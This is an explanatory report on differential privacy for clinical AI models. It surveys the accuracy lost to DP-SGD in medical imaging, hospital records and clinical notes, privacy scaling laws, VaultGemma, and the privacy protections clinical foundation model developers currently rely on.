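A patient-level guarantee covers only the records that the developer knows belong to one person. If two hospitals each release a model with a patient-level ε of 1, a patient treated at both has a total ε of about 1.5. Neither hospital can calculate this total without knowing about the other's model and patients.

If the hospitals train one model together and don't link their records, a person treated at two of them counts as two patients. That person's guarantee then has twice the μ, which corresponds to an ε of a little over 2. Charles and colleagues cite work by Kato and colleagues on users whose data is split across several organisations. Kato and colleagues cap each user's records and apply the general group privacy formulas. Hospitals could also match their patients before training, but they would have to do so without revealing to each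 other who their patients are.

### Notes that mention relatives

One record can also concern several people, as in the earlier example of relatives' notes that mention a woman's Huntington's disease. A guarantee for each patient does not automatically cover what other patients' notes reveal about her.

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a privacy definition for examples that concern several people. The developer lists everyone each example concerns, such as the sender and all recipients of an email. The guarantee then limits how much the model could change if someone replaced the content of every example that concerns one person. It protects what the examples contain but not the list of who is connected to whom.

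To train under this definition, the developer selects a subset of the data in which nobody appears in more than k examples. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, so Ganesh and colleagues instead sort the examples by how many people each one involves, starting with the fewest, and add each example unless it would put someone over the limit of k.

They tested the rule on about 1.7 million abstracts of scientific papers, treating each abstract's authors as the people it concerned. With a cap of 2, the rule kept 370,019 abstracts, about a fifth. An exact solver kept only about 1% more, so the cap accounted for almost all the lost abstracts. The rule also favours examples that concern few people. The resulting model did worse than one trained on a random subset of the same size, by about as much as if ε had been divided by 1.4 or more.

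In a hospital, the same rule would tend to discard the notes with the most family history, which are the ones a model needs to learn about inherited disease. It would also require a list of the people in each note. Email addresses provide that list automatically, but a phrase such as "sister had breast cancer at 41" does not identify the sister, who may be a patient at the same hospital.

### When a patient withdraws

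If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can leave their records out of future training runs, and their total privacy loss stops growing. The hospital cannot reduce the loss from models it has already released, because other people may have copies. If those models were trained with a patient-level guarantee, they reveal little about whether the patient took part. A record-level guarantee provides that assurance for each of the patient's records separately, but not for all of them together.

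Releasing a new model after the withdrawal does not add to the patient's privacy loss. Someone could compare the old and new models for traces of the patient, but the new one was trained without that patient's data. The comparison is therefore post-processing of the old model, and the original limit still holds. Models trained without differential privacy have no such limit, and comparing two versions could reveal whose data was removed.

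The patients who stay lose more privacy, however, because every retraining run uses their data again. If the hospital retrained its model every month to honour withdrawals, with ε = 4 each time, a patient who stayed all year would reach a μ of about 3.2, which is basically non-private on Dong and colleagues' scale. Removing all withdrawn records at the next yearly retraining instead would keep μ at 0.92 for that year, but patients who had withdrawn could wait up to a year for a model trained without their data.

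## How much accuracy do clinical models lose when they are fine-tuned with DP-SGD?

The loss ranges from about 0.02 in AUROC to nearly all of a model's diagnostic ability. Private fine-tuning works best on images when the model was pretrained on the same kind of image, and much worse on small datasets without such pretraining. The few results for hospital records and clinical notes are also poor.

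### The pattern across 74 studies

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical deep learning published up to March 2025. They found that performance usually stays close to that of ordinary training when ε is between 5 and 10, particularly for images, but often drops sharply when ε is near 1. The table gives some of the results they collected, with each private model's ε in brackets.

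| Data | Measure | No privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 99.7% | 92% (0.5) | 99.3% (8.0) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 90% | 84% (0.5) | 87% (7.9) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90% (10) |
| Speech recordings | Accuracy | 99% | 88% (0.9) | 95% (7.5) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69% | about 43% (3) | 61% (10) |

The studies used different models, measures and privacy accounting, and few tested several privacy budgets. Small differences may also be due to chance. In one study of tissue slides, for example, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 but 78% at ε = 10, even though the looser budget requires less noise.

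The privacy budgets at which models perform well give a fairly weak guarantee, since ε = 10 still allows membership inference attacks with an AUC of up to 0.92.

Accuracy fell sharply in some early experiments on small datasets. Singh, Sikka and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Residual Networks for Medical Imagery*, fine-tuned a network of about 11 million parameters pretrained on everyday photographs. On about 5,800 chest X-rays, its accuracy at detecting pneumonia fell from 90% to between 78% and 80%, depending on the noise. On about 3,600 retinal photographs, its accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale fell from 80% to between 43% and 51%. Singh and colleagues reported the scale of the noise but not ε, so it is unclear how strong the privacy guarantee was.

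### Chest X-rays from five starting points

The most informative comparison so far is the 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, which used 591,884 chest X-rays in five datasets from four countries. The model had to detect collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia, and recognise X-rays with no finding. The researchers fine-tuned the same 49.5-million-parameter network on each dataset from five starting points, without differential privacy and at four privacy budgets. The table shows the average AUROC over the five datasets for three of these settings.

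| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained without privacy | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

Without differential privacy, the four pretrained models were within 3 points of each other. At ε ≤ 1, the gap between the best and worst of them was about 15 points, and the model initialized with random weights performed close to chance. The content of the pretraining images mattered more than their number. DINOv3, pretrained on about 1.7 billion web images, did worse than a model pretrained on 153,255 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR.

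Pretraining privately on the same X-rays, at ε = 7.93, lowered the final AUROC by about 5 points at every fine-tuning budget. When fine-tuned at ε ≤ 1, the privately pretrained model still scored 4 points higher than a model started from DINOv3 and 10 points higher than one started from ImageNet. But it did slightly worse than DINOv3 when fine-tuning was not private, so private pretraining is mainly useful to hospitals that also intend to fine-tune privately.

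The small loss after chest X-ray pretraining was measured in two models that had already learned to detect the same five findings, so both were working classifiers before fine-tuning began. On VinDr-CXR, the smallest dataset, the best version at ε ≤ 1 came after two passes over the data. In seven private runs, all starting from chest X-ray pretraining, the best version came after the first pass. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that further noisy training can move such a model away from a good starting point faster than it improves it. A hospital that wants to detect a condition missing from the pretraining labels would probably lose more accuracy.

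With the best starting point, loosening the budget from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9 recovered only about 1 of the 5 points. One reason is that the noise did not fall very much. On CheXpert, the noise multiplier went from 1.12 to 0.57, although the looser budget also allowed more training steps. Some of the remaining gap may come from clipping, which was used at every budget, and from other differences in training. For example, the private runs used no data augmentation, while the ordinary runs randomly flipped and rotated the images.

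Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reduced the performance loss from DP-SGD by training fewer parameters. They tested LoRA on two datasets, training about 2.2 million parameters instead of 49.5 million. For a model with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, LoRA reduced the loss at ε ≤ 1 from 3.8 to 1.8 points on VinDr-CXR and from 5.5 to 2.5 points on CheXpert. LoRA helped the model pretrained on ImageNet even more, adding 10 points on average, but that model still performed worse than the one pretrained on chest X-rays. Training only the final layer, which has 3,845 parameters, usually worked better than training the whole network but not as well as LoRA.

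Network size mattered little. A version with 27.8 million parameters differed from the larger one by 1.7 points on average, and neither size was consistently better. This fits the earlier finding that the total length of the noise vector overstates the harm to large models.

### Dataset size and batch size

A small dataset needs more noise for the same guarantee, but the effect on accuracy depends on how the model was pretrained. With ImageNet pretraining, the model lost 29 points at ε ≤ 1 on VinDr-CXR, which has 12,000 training images, and between 13 and 17 points on the other four datasets, which have 77,870 to 137,902. With ordinary chest X-ray pretraining, VinDr-CXR had the smallest loss of the five, at 3.8 points. A hospital with few patients therefore has the most to gain from finding a model already trained for a similar task.

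The batches in this study were also small, averaging about 128 X-rays. At ε ≤ 1 on CheXpert, the noise vector was typically about 60 times as long as the longest possible averaged gradient. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 4,096, the noise vector would have been only about twice as long as that gradient, but the larger batch would have used up the privacy budget in fewer steps.

On everyday photographs, researchers have recovered much of the lost accuracy by using very large batches, long training and huge public pretraining datasets. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that a hospital training on its own patients' data rarely has these resources. Even with small batches, each pass over the data took about twice as long with DP-SGD as without it.

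Protecting patients instead of individual records can make the training set much smaller. For its patient-level models, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) kept only each patient's most recent record, which cut one electrocardiogram dataset from 475,512 training records to 146,332 and another from about 6.1 million to 1.8 million. With the same privacy budget, clipping limit and number of steps, the noise in each averaged gradient would be more than three times as large.

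### Marking organs and lesions

Segmentation models mark which pixels of an image belong to an organ or a lesion. Researchers usually score them with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap between the model's markings and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two marked areas. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

Parsarad, Shandilya and Wagner (2026), in *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement*, tested DP-SGD on retinal scans and on 100 lung CT images from patients with COVID-19. They mainly used ε = 200, a budget so loose that the formal guarantee gives practically no protection against membership inference. They justified this choice by citing earlier work in which even looser budgets helped stop attackers from reconstructing images.

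Accuracy still fell considerably on the lung images. UNet++, a general segmentation network, lost about 0.11 in Dice score and ended at about 0.50. Inf-Net, designed for COVID-19 infections, was the best model without privacy but lost about 0.22 and ended at about 0.45. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best model without privacy will also be the best with it.

Accuracy also depended on the clipping method. One method, designed to keep clipped gradients closer to the originals, did much worse than the others at finding fluid in retinal scans. It gives less weight to small gradients, which are often treated as noise in classification. Parsarad and colleagues suggest that in segmentation, small gradients can carry information about edges and fine structures. Adding a step that fills small gaps and removes stray specks improved the segmentations from many of the private models.

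They also cite two earlier studies that reported little loss at much stricter budgets, ε = 1.5 for dental scans and about 2.7 for liver scans. They attribute the difference partly to the large, well-defined structures in those scans.

*CANAL* (2026) trains a segmentation model on features from three teacher models. It adds noise to those features instead of using DP-SGD, and divides the privacy budget unevenly among them. The table shows its Dice scores.

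| Images | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 0.708 | 0.750 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| Skin lesions | 0.831 | 0.845 |

These figures measure the accuracy lost by tightening the privacy budget, which is less than the total accuracy lost to differential privacy. But they suggest that segmentation at single-digit values of ε is possible for more than livers and teeth.

### Structured hospital records

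The best-known results for structured records show much larger accuracy losses. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an older public database of de-identified hospital records. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network for each of three prediction tasks, and averaged the AUROC over tests on different years.

| Prediction | Model | No privacy | Private | ε |
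|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
| Stay longer than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay longer than three days | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

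Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the differences to how rare the important cases are. Deaths were a minority of the outcomes, while the other two tasks were more evenly balanced. Clipping and noise suppress what a model learns from unusual patients, who in the mortality task are the most important to identify. This would explain why mortality prediction lost the most accuracy, even though the models for blood pressure drugs had stricter privacy budgets.

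The same paper reports large losses even with almost no privacy protection. The average AUROC of a chest X-ray model pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84, but it also fell to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which gives essentially no privacy guarantee. The AUROC of the neural network for predicting mortality had already fallen to 0.59 at an ε of about 159,000. Clipping or poorly suited training settings must therefore explain much of these losses.

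Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues later used the same X-ray collection, with five labels instead of 14. At ε ≤ 1, they reached 0.592 with ImageNet pretraining and 0.737 with ordinary chest X-ray pretraining. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence for Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that hospitals should not apply DP-SGD without adapting it, but weaker evidence about the best accuracy that private training can achieve.

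Very little work has since tested DP-SGD on the transformers that now learn from coded patient histories. In Mohammadi and colleagues' review, all three DP-SGD studies that used EHR data generated synthetic data instead of fine-tuning a model to predict outcomes. The architectures compared in the review included no vision transformers or other large-scale models. Imaging research gives little reason to expect transformers to train well with DP-SGD, since *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) notes that they have trained unstably with it and that most private medical imaging models are convolutional networks.

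So there is no good estimate of how much accuracy a hospital would lose by fine-tuning an EHR transformer with DP-SGD. Pretraining should help, as it does with images. But while a language model can start from public web text, a model of coded histories would naturally be pretrained on other patients' records.

### Coding discharge summaries

The most useful comparison for clinical text is in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025). Its models predicted which of the 50 most common ICD-9 codes applied to a discharge summary from MIMIC-III. ICD-9 is an older standard list of diagnoses used for billing and statistics. The training set had 44,778 notes, with an average of 4.5 codes per note.

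Dufour and Duncan compared four ways to train a classifier with 1 billion parameters. All four used LoRA, so the final classifier had about 0.53 million trainable parameters.

1. **Ordinary fine-tuning** used the real notes without clipping or noise.
2. **Direct private training** used DP-SGD on the real notes.
3. **Synthetic notes** came from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned, with DP-SGD, to write a note for a given set of codes. The classifier then trained on 44,778 of these notes.
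4. **Distillation** used two 3-billion-parameter teachers trained with DP-SGD, each with half the privacy budget. One wrote synthetic notes and the other scored every code for each note. The smaller classifier learned to reproduce those scores.

In the last two methods, the final classifier never trains on real notes, so its training is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

The table gives micro-F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes the model finds. A perfect score is 1, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.52.

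| ε | Direct private training | Synthetic notes | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.228 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.330 |

The best private model kept only 63% of the ordinary model's F1 score. Dufour and Duncan also report that the ordinary model got 9.9% of its yes-or-no decisions about codes wrong, compared with 21.6% for the best private one. Together with the F1 scores and the average of 4.5 codes per note, these error rates imply that both models found about 2.7 of the correct codes per note, but the ordinary model added about three wrong codes and the private one about nine. A person checking the private model's suggestions would have to reject most of them.

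### Why distillation did best

Dufour and Duncan attribute the success of distillation partly to the larger teachers, which were less affected by the noise. At ε = 2, a 3-billion-parameter teacher had a micro-F1 of 0.282, compared with 0.258 for the smaller model trained directly at the same privacy budget. The teacher's scores also give the smaller model more information than a list of codes, because they show how plausible each diagnosis is. A note might score high for heart failure, moderately for atrial fibrillation and low for everything else. The distilled model scored slightly higher than its teacher, at 0.330 compared with 0.321.

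At a total ε of 2, each teacher had a privacy budget of only 1. The teachers then performed too poorly to be worth copying, and direct training worked better.

Synthetic notes did poorly at every budget. Dufour and Duncan conclude that the private generator failed to reproduce the variety and clinical detail of real discharge summaries. That can't be the whole explanation, because distillation did better with synthetic notes from a generator that had only half the budget. The labels probably also mattered. If the generator is given the code for kidney failure but writes a note that never suggests the condition, the classifier learns from a wrong label. In distillation, the second teacher scores the note the generator actually wrote.

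The advantage of distillation over direct training is less certain than the gap between private and ordinary training. Dufour and Duncan trained each model with a single random seed and did little tuning, so a difference of 0.026 could be partly chance. Distillation also took 49 hours at ε = 6, while direct training took just under 10. All the models used only the first 512 tokens of each note, about 17% of an average summary. Using more of each note might raise the scores of both private and ordinary models, but the effect on the gap between them is hard to predict.

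Their privacy test adds little to the formal guarantee. It used a simple classifier to recognise members from five features of the model's output, such as its error and confidence, without using reference models. The attack AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 for the private models and only 0.565 for the non-private one. An attack that barely works on an unprotected model can't show how well differential privacy protects patients, especially those with unusual records.

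### Why text lost more than X-rays

F1 and AUROC are not directly comparable, but both studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a condition is rare. This area fell from 0.571 to 0.491 (a relative loss of 14%) for X-rays with the best starting point at ε ≤ 1, and from 0.565 to 0.347 (39%) for discharge summaries with distillation at ε = 6. The loss was therefore larger for text, even with a looser privacy budget, although the two studies averaged over their labels differently.

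The number of labels may be one reason. Clipping limits each example's total gradient, which has to cover 50 codes rather than the five findings in the X-ray study. Many codes also have few examples, and the private models generally did worse on rarer ones. On coronary artery disease, which had 11,011 cases, the model trained with distillation at ε = 6 still reached an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.78 without privacy.

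The models also differed in their training before DP-SGD. The best X-ray models had already learned the same task from other patients' data. The language model had no such training in ICD-9 coding, so it had to learn much more of its task from noisy gradients.

### What loss could a clinician accept?

A 5-point drop in AUROC is hard to interpret clinically because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a clinician uses the model at only one. In the X-ray study, training with ε ≤ 1 from the best starting point reduced average sensitivity from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%.

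Suppose those averages applied to pneumonia in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have it.

| Model | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray pretraining, no privacy | 81 | 19 | 197 |
| Chest X-ray pretraining, ε ≤ 1 | 78 | 22 | 251 |
| ImageNet pretraining, ε ≤ 1 | 67 | 33 | 368 |

With the better private model, doctors would miss three more cases and follow up 54 more false alarms. The hospital could lower the threshold to find those three patients, but that would cause still more false alarms. These extra errors might be acceptable if the model only sets the order in which a radiologist reads the X-rays, but they would be harder to justify if nobody reviewed the X-rays it labeled normal. Losses for particular groups of patients can also be larger than these averages.

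Calibration improved with private training, which could be misleading. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20 of them will have it. At ε ≤ 1, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 17.2 to 8.4 percentage points for the best starting point. One likely reason is that training gave extra weight to X-rays with a finding, which pushes predicted risks too high, and clipping limited that extra weight.

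At ε ≤ 1, the model with random weights had the smallest gap, 5.8 points, although its diagnoses were close to guesses. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every patient the average risk, but that doesn't help decide whom to treat. A hospital should therefore check sensitivity and specificity as well as calibration.

The acceptable loss also depends on what the hospital could use instead. One alternative is a model trained without differential privacy on other hospitals' patients, which reveals nothing about the hospital's own patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of five datasets in turn and training on the other four. The table compares the AUROC of these models with that of models trained on the hospital's own data. All the models started from ordinary chest X-ray pretraining.

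| Test dataset | Own data, no privacy | Own data, ε ≤ 1 | Other four datasets, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| CheXpert | 0.835 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.777 |
| PadChest | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.888 | 0.835 | 0.726 |

On three datasets, private training on local data beat non-private training on other hospitals' data by only about 1 point or less, and on ChestX-ray14 it was 4 points worse. On UKA-CXR, it was about 11 points better because the X-rays came mainly from intensive care, and models trained elsewhere fitted those patients poorly. LoRA strengthens the case for private training, since it raised the private results to 0.925 on VinDr-CXR and 0.810 on CheXpert. Non-private training also leaves the other hospitals' patients without a formal privacy guarantee.

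## Can a clinical foundation model be pretrained with differential privacy from the start?

A developer with records from about 100 million patients could probably pretrain a model privately at a tolerable noise level, but a single hospital could not. The best evidence comes from a language model that Google pretrained on ordinary text, using differential privacy from random weights onward. It performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

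### Why pretraining is harder than fine-tuning

Pretraining starts from random weights. In the chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, models trained from random weights stayed close to chance at every privacy budget. Low-rank adapters don't solve this problem, because they depend on frozen weights that are already useful. Pretraining has to update every parameter, so every parameter receives noise.

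The guarantee also has to hold for everyone in the training corpus, throughout a much longer run. In return, the finished model contains no unprotected data. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) points out that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised during pretraining, and that anyone who downloads the weights can search for it.

### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts how a model's error changes with its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. For ordinary language models, such laws led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how these laws differ for private training.

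They trained BERT models, which learn by predicting hidden words in a text, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They tried 18 noise levels and no noise, and recorded the error over 128,000 steps. They measured noise by the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient. With a clipping limit of 1, this ratio equals σ/B.

They assumed that this ratio, not ε itself, determines how well a model of a given size learns in a given number of steps. This let them reuse the same runs for any combination of ε, batch size and number of people. For each combination, they used privacy accounting software to find the required ratio, then used the runs to estimate the error at that ratio.

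The table shows the best settings they found for ε = 4, assuming each person contributes one text. The last column converts their predicted error to perplexity.

| People | Parameters | People per batch | Steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 | 770 |
| 1 million | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 100 |
| 10 million | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 17 |
| 100 million | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 5.3 |
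| 1 billion | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 3.4 |

For a fixed amount of computation, a private model should be smaller than a non-private one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so a model a tenth the size can be trained with batches ten times as large. In private training, the larger batches often help more than the extra parameters would, because they dilute the noise. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.

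Choosing model and batch size by the ordinary rule can waste most of a training run. With 10 million people and 10¹⁹ operations, the rule gives a model of roughly 335 million parameters and batches of about 1,300, which performed very poorly at most privacy budgets. For ε between 1 and 10, good settings usually have 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more as it does at ε = 1 than without privacy.

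More computation eventually stops helping too, unless the developer also finds more people or accepts a weaker guarantee.

These predictions assume that a larger batch with the same noise-batch ratio would work equally well. McKenna and colleagues ran their main experiments with batches of 1,024, and when they tested the assumption on their smallest model, batch size had effects that they could not fully explain. But Google later used a modified version of the scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the model's final error was within 1% of the prediction.

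### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released for public download in September 2025. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as its earlier Gemma 2 model. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. At that batch size, the noise multiplier of 0.614 made the noise vector typically about 4% as long as the longest possible averaged gradient.

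VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences. Google's sampling could also repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Someone who appears in many sequences therefore has weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests. Hospital records usually map clearly to individual patients, and Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a blog post announcing the model, say that user-level privacy would be a better choice for data that maps clearly to users.

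The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
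| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Differentially private training may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma also scored almost nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

VaultGemma recalls facts particularly poorly, and this affects the text it writes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured FactScore, the percentage of claims in a text that a reference source supports. On science topics, the average was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. Only 81 of VaultGemma's 778 responses scored at least 50%, compared with 219 of 819 for Gemma 3.

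Some loss of this kind follows from the guarantee. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can learn facts that occur in many. A privately pretrained clinical model would have the same difficulty with a drug reaction that only one patient in its data had.

Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when Google allowed small differences, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text. The test measured extraction, so the formal guarantee remains the better evidence about membership inference.

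Google does not appear to have released a successor to VaultGemma by December 2026. Sinha (2026), a VaultGemma author, later presented the software library behind the model as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data, in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

### How many patients would be enough?

Clinical foundation models vary widely in how many patients they are trained on. Delphi-2M, which predicts the risk of more than 1,000 diseases, was trained on data from 400,000 people in the UK, according to Nature Asia. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier models trained on 1.6 million patients (BEHRT), 28 million (Med-BERT) and 55 million (MOTOR).

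The Comet models were trained on the records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a database of de-identified records that hospitals share through Epic, the largest American supplier of health record software. In England, the Foresight model was trained on the records of about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter for private pretraining. It makes the following assumptions.

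- Each patient's whole history is one training example, which makes the guarantee patient-level.
- The budget is ε = 4 with δ = 10⁻⁹, and trial runs use none of it. An attacker could then identify at most about 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.
- The model has 1 billion parameters, like the largest Comet model, and training updates all of them.
- Training takes 10,000 steps with Poisson sampling. McKenna and colleagues found that the best number of steps was typically around this figure.
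- The average batch is either 10,000 patients or 500,000, which is close to VaultGemma's batch size.
- The clipping limit is the same in every case.

The table gives the typical length of the noise in one update as a multiple of the longest possible averaged gradient. This multiple is σ√d/B. For 200,000 patients, for example, the budget requires a σ of about 7.5, so the multiple is 7.5 × 31,623 / 10,000, or about 24.

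| Patients | Batch of 10,000 | Batch of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 24 | not possible |
| 1 million | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 10 million | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.06 |

With the smaller batch, 500 times as many patients reduces the noise only about 15-fold. Most of the reduction comes by 10 million patients, and going from 10 million to 100 million lowers σ only from about 0.65 to 0.5. At 100 million, each patient enters one batch on average, and that batch still needs enough noise to hide the patient's record. The earlier rule that batch size cancels out of the noise formula does not apply when batches contain such a small share of the patients.

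The larger batch solves this problem by spreading the noise over 50 times as many patients. With 100 million patients, the noise is about 370 times smaller than with 200,000. But large batches help only when there are enough patients, and with 1 million they reduce the noise by just 10%. McKenna and colleagues give a rough formula for the batch size at which the benefit starts to diminish, N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people and T is the number of steps. Here, that batch size is 20,000 for 1 million patients and 2 million for 100 million.

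With 100 million patients, the noise in each update is not much greater than the 0.04 in VaultGemma's training. With Foresight's 57 million people, it would be about 0.1.

A hospital with 200,000 patients could reduce its noise figure from 24 to about 0.7 by training a smaller model, with 4.6 million parameters, for fewer steps (1,800). McKenna and colleagues recommend these settings for 100,000 people, but the resulting language model would have a perplexity of about 770. Medical codes are more predictable than English, so an EHR model might do better, but it would be far too small to call a foundation model.

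A large developer could probably do the computation. Comet's data has about 1,280 tokens per patient, so 10,000 batches of 500,000 patients would contain about 6.4 trillion tokens. This is nearly four times the 1.7 trillion that Waxler and colleagues used for their largest model, and clipping each patient's gradient would add more computation.

EHR models might also have to shrink less than language models. The largest Comet model already used about 1,700 tokens per parameter, which is within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend for private training. For 100 million people, they suggest 330 million parameters, about a third of that model's size.

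Cosmos also helps with patient-level privacy because it merges each person's records from different health systems. A developer would still have to prepare the data differently. Waxler and colleagues packed several patients' histories into one training sequence, but a patient-level guarantee requires a separate gradient for each patient. Many patients' histories are also longer than the 8,192 tokens the model can process at once, so the developer would have to shorten them or split them and average the gradients from the pieces.

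This calculation estimates noise, not accuracy. VaultGemma was trained with even less noise in each update and still performed much worse than a current non-private model. A private Comet would probably lose some accuracy too, though only a full training run could show how much.

### Starting from public data

Most developers start with a model that somebody else pretrained on public data and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that this is often the better choice in practice.

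Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini criticised the approach in a 2022 paper, arguing that the public web contains private information. People write online about their relatives' illnesses, for example, and hackers post stolen records. A model that a developer describes as private because of how it was fine-tuned may still reveal what it memorised from the web. *VaultGemma* cites their paper in warning that the label can create a false sense of security.

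This objection is less serious for a hospital than it sounds, because patients whose data is only in the fine-tuning set keep their full guarantee, whatever the model learned earlier. The people at risk are those in the web data, and they were already at risk before the hospital fine-tuned the model. The hospital still has a reason to care about them if it publishes the model. It could look for a model whose developer filtered out personal information, as Google did for certain kinds, but filters miss some of it and give no formal limit on leakage. Starting from VaultGemma instead would give both stages of training a guarantee, but VaultGemma is a weaker model.

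Tramèr and colleagues also objected that web data may not resemble medical data, in which case success on everyday photographs would exaggerate how well the approach works in hospitals. The X-ray results support this objection. Replacing labelled photographs with chest X-rays in pretraining improved AUROC 2.2 to 3.7 times as much as replacing them with unlabelled web images.

However, the better pretraining images were also patients' X-rays, so pretraining on them would need a privacy guarantee too, as in Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' privately pretrained model.

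Public text can partly replace clinical notes, but not coded patient histories. Synthetic histories could fill that gap, and Nature Asia describes Delphi-2M's synthetic data as protecting privacy while remaining useful for training other models. But unless such a generator was trained with differential privacy, nothing formally limits what its output reveals about the original patients.

### What developers of clinical models rely on

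No clinical foundation model in use or close to release appears to have been pretrained with differential privacy. Developers rely mainly on removing identifiers and controlling who can use the data and the model.

Epic now calls its Cosmos-based models Curiosity. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported in August that 20 healthcare organisations were validating them and that Epic planned to build them into its record software in March 2027. Waxler and colleagues describe ordinary training with batches of 512 sequences and do not mention differential privacy.

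Epic (2026) says that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers who query it cannot extract patient data. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only approved people at participating organisations can access the Cosmos database directly, and nobody can buy access.

These controls make an attack harder, and membership alone would reveal little about someone in a dataset of 118 million people. But an attacker might learn more by inferring a missing diagnosis for a patient with an unusual history. Token counts suggest that the largest Comet model was trained on more than 11 passes over its data, and Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes make membership attacks more successful. In August 2025, 310 health systems participated in Cosmos, so many people could misuse their access.

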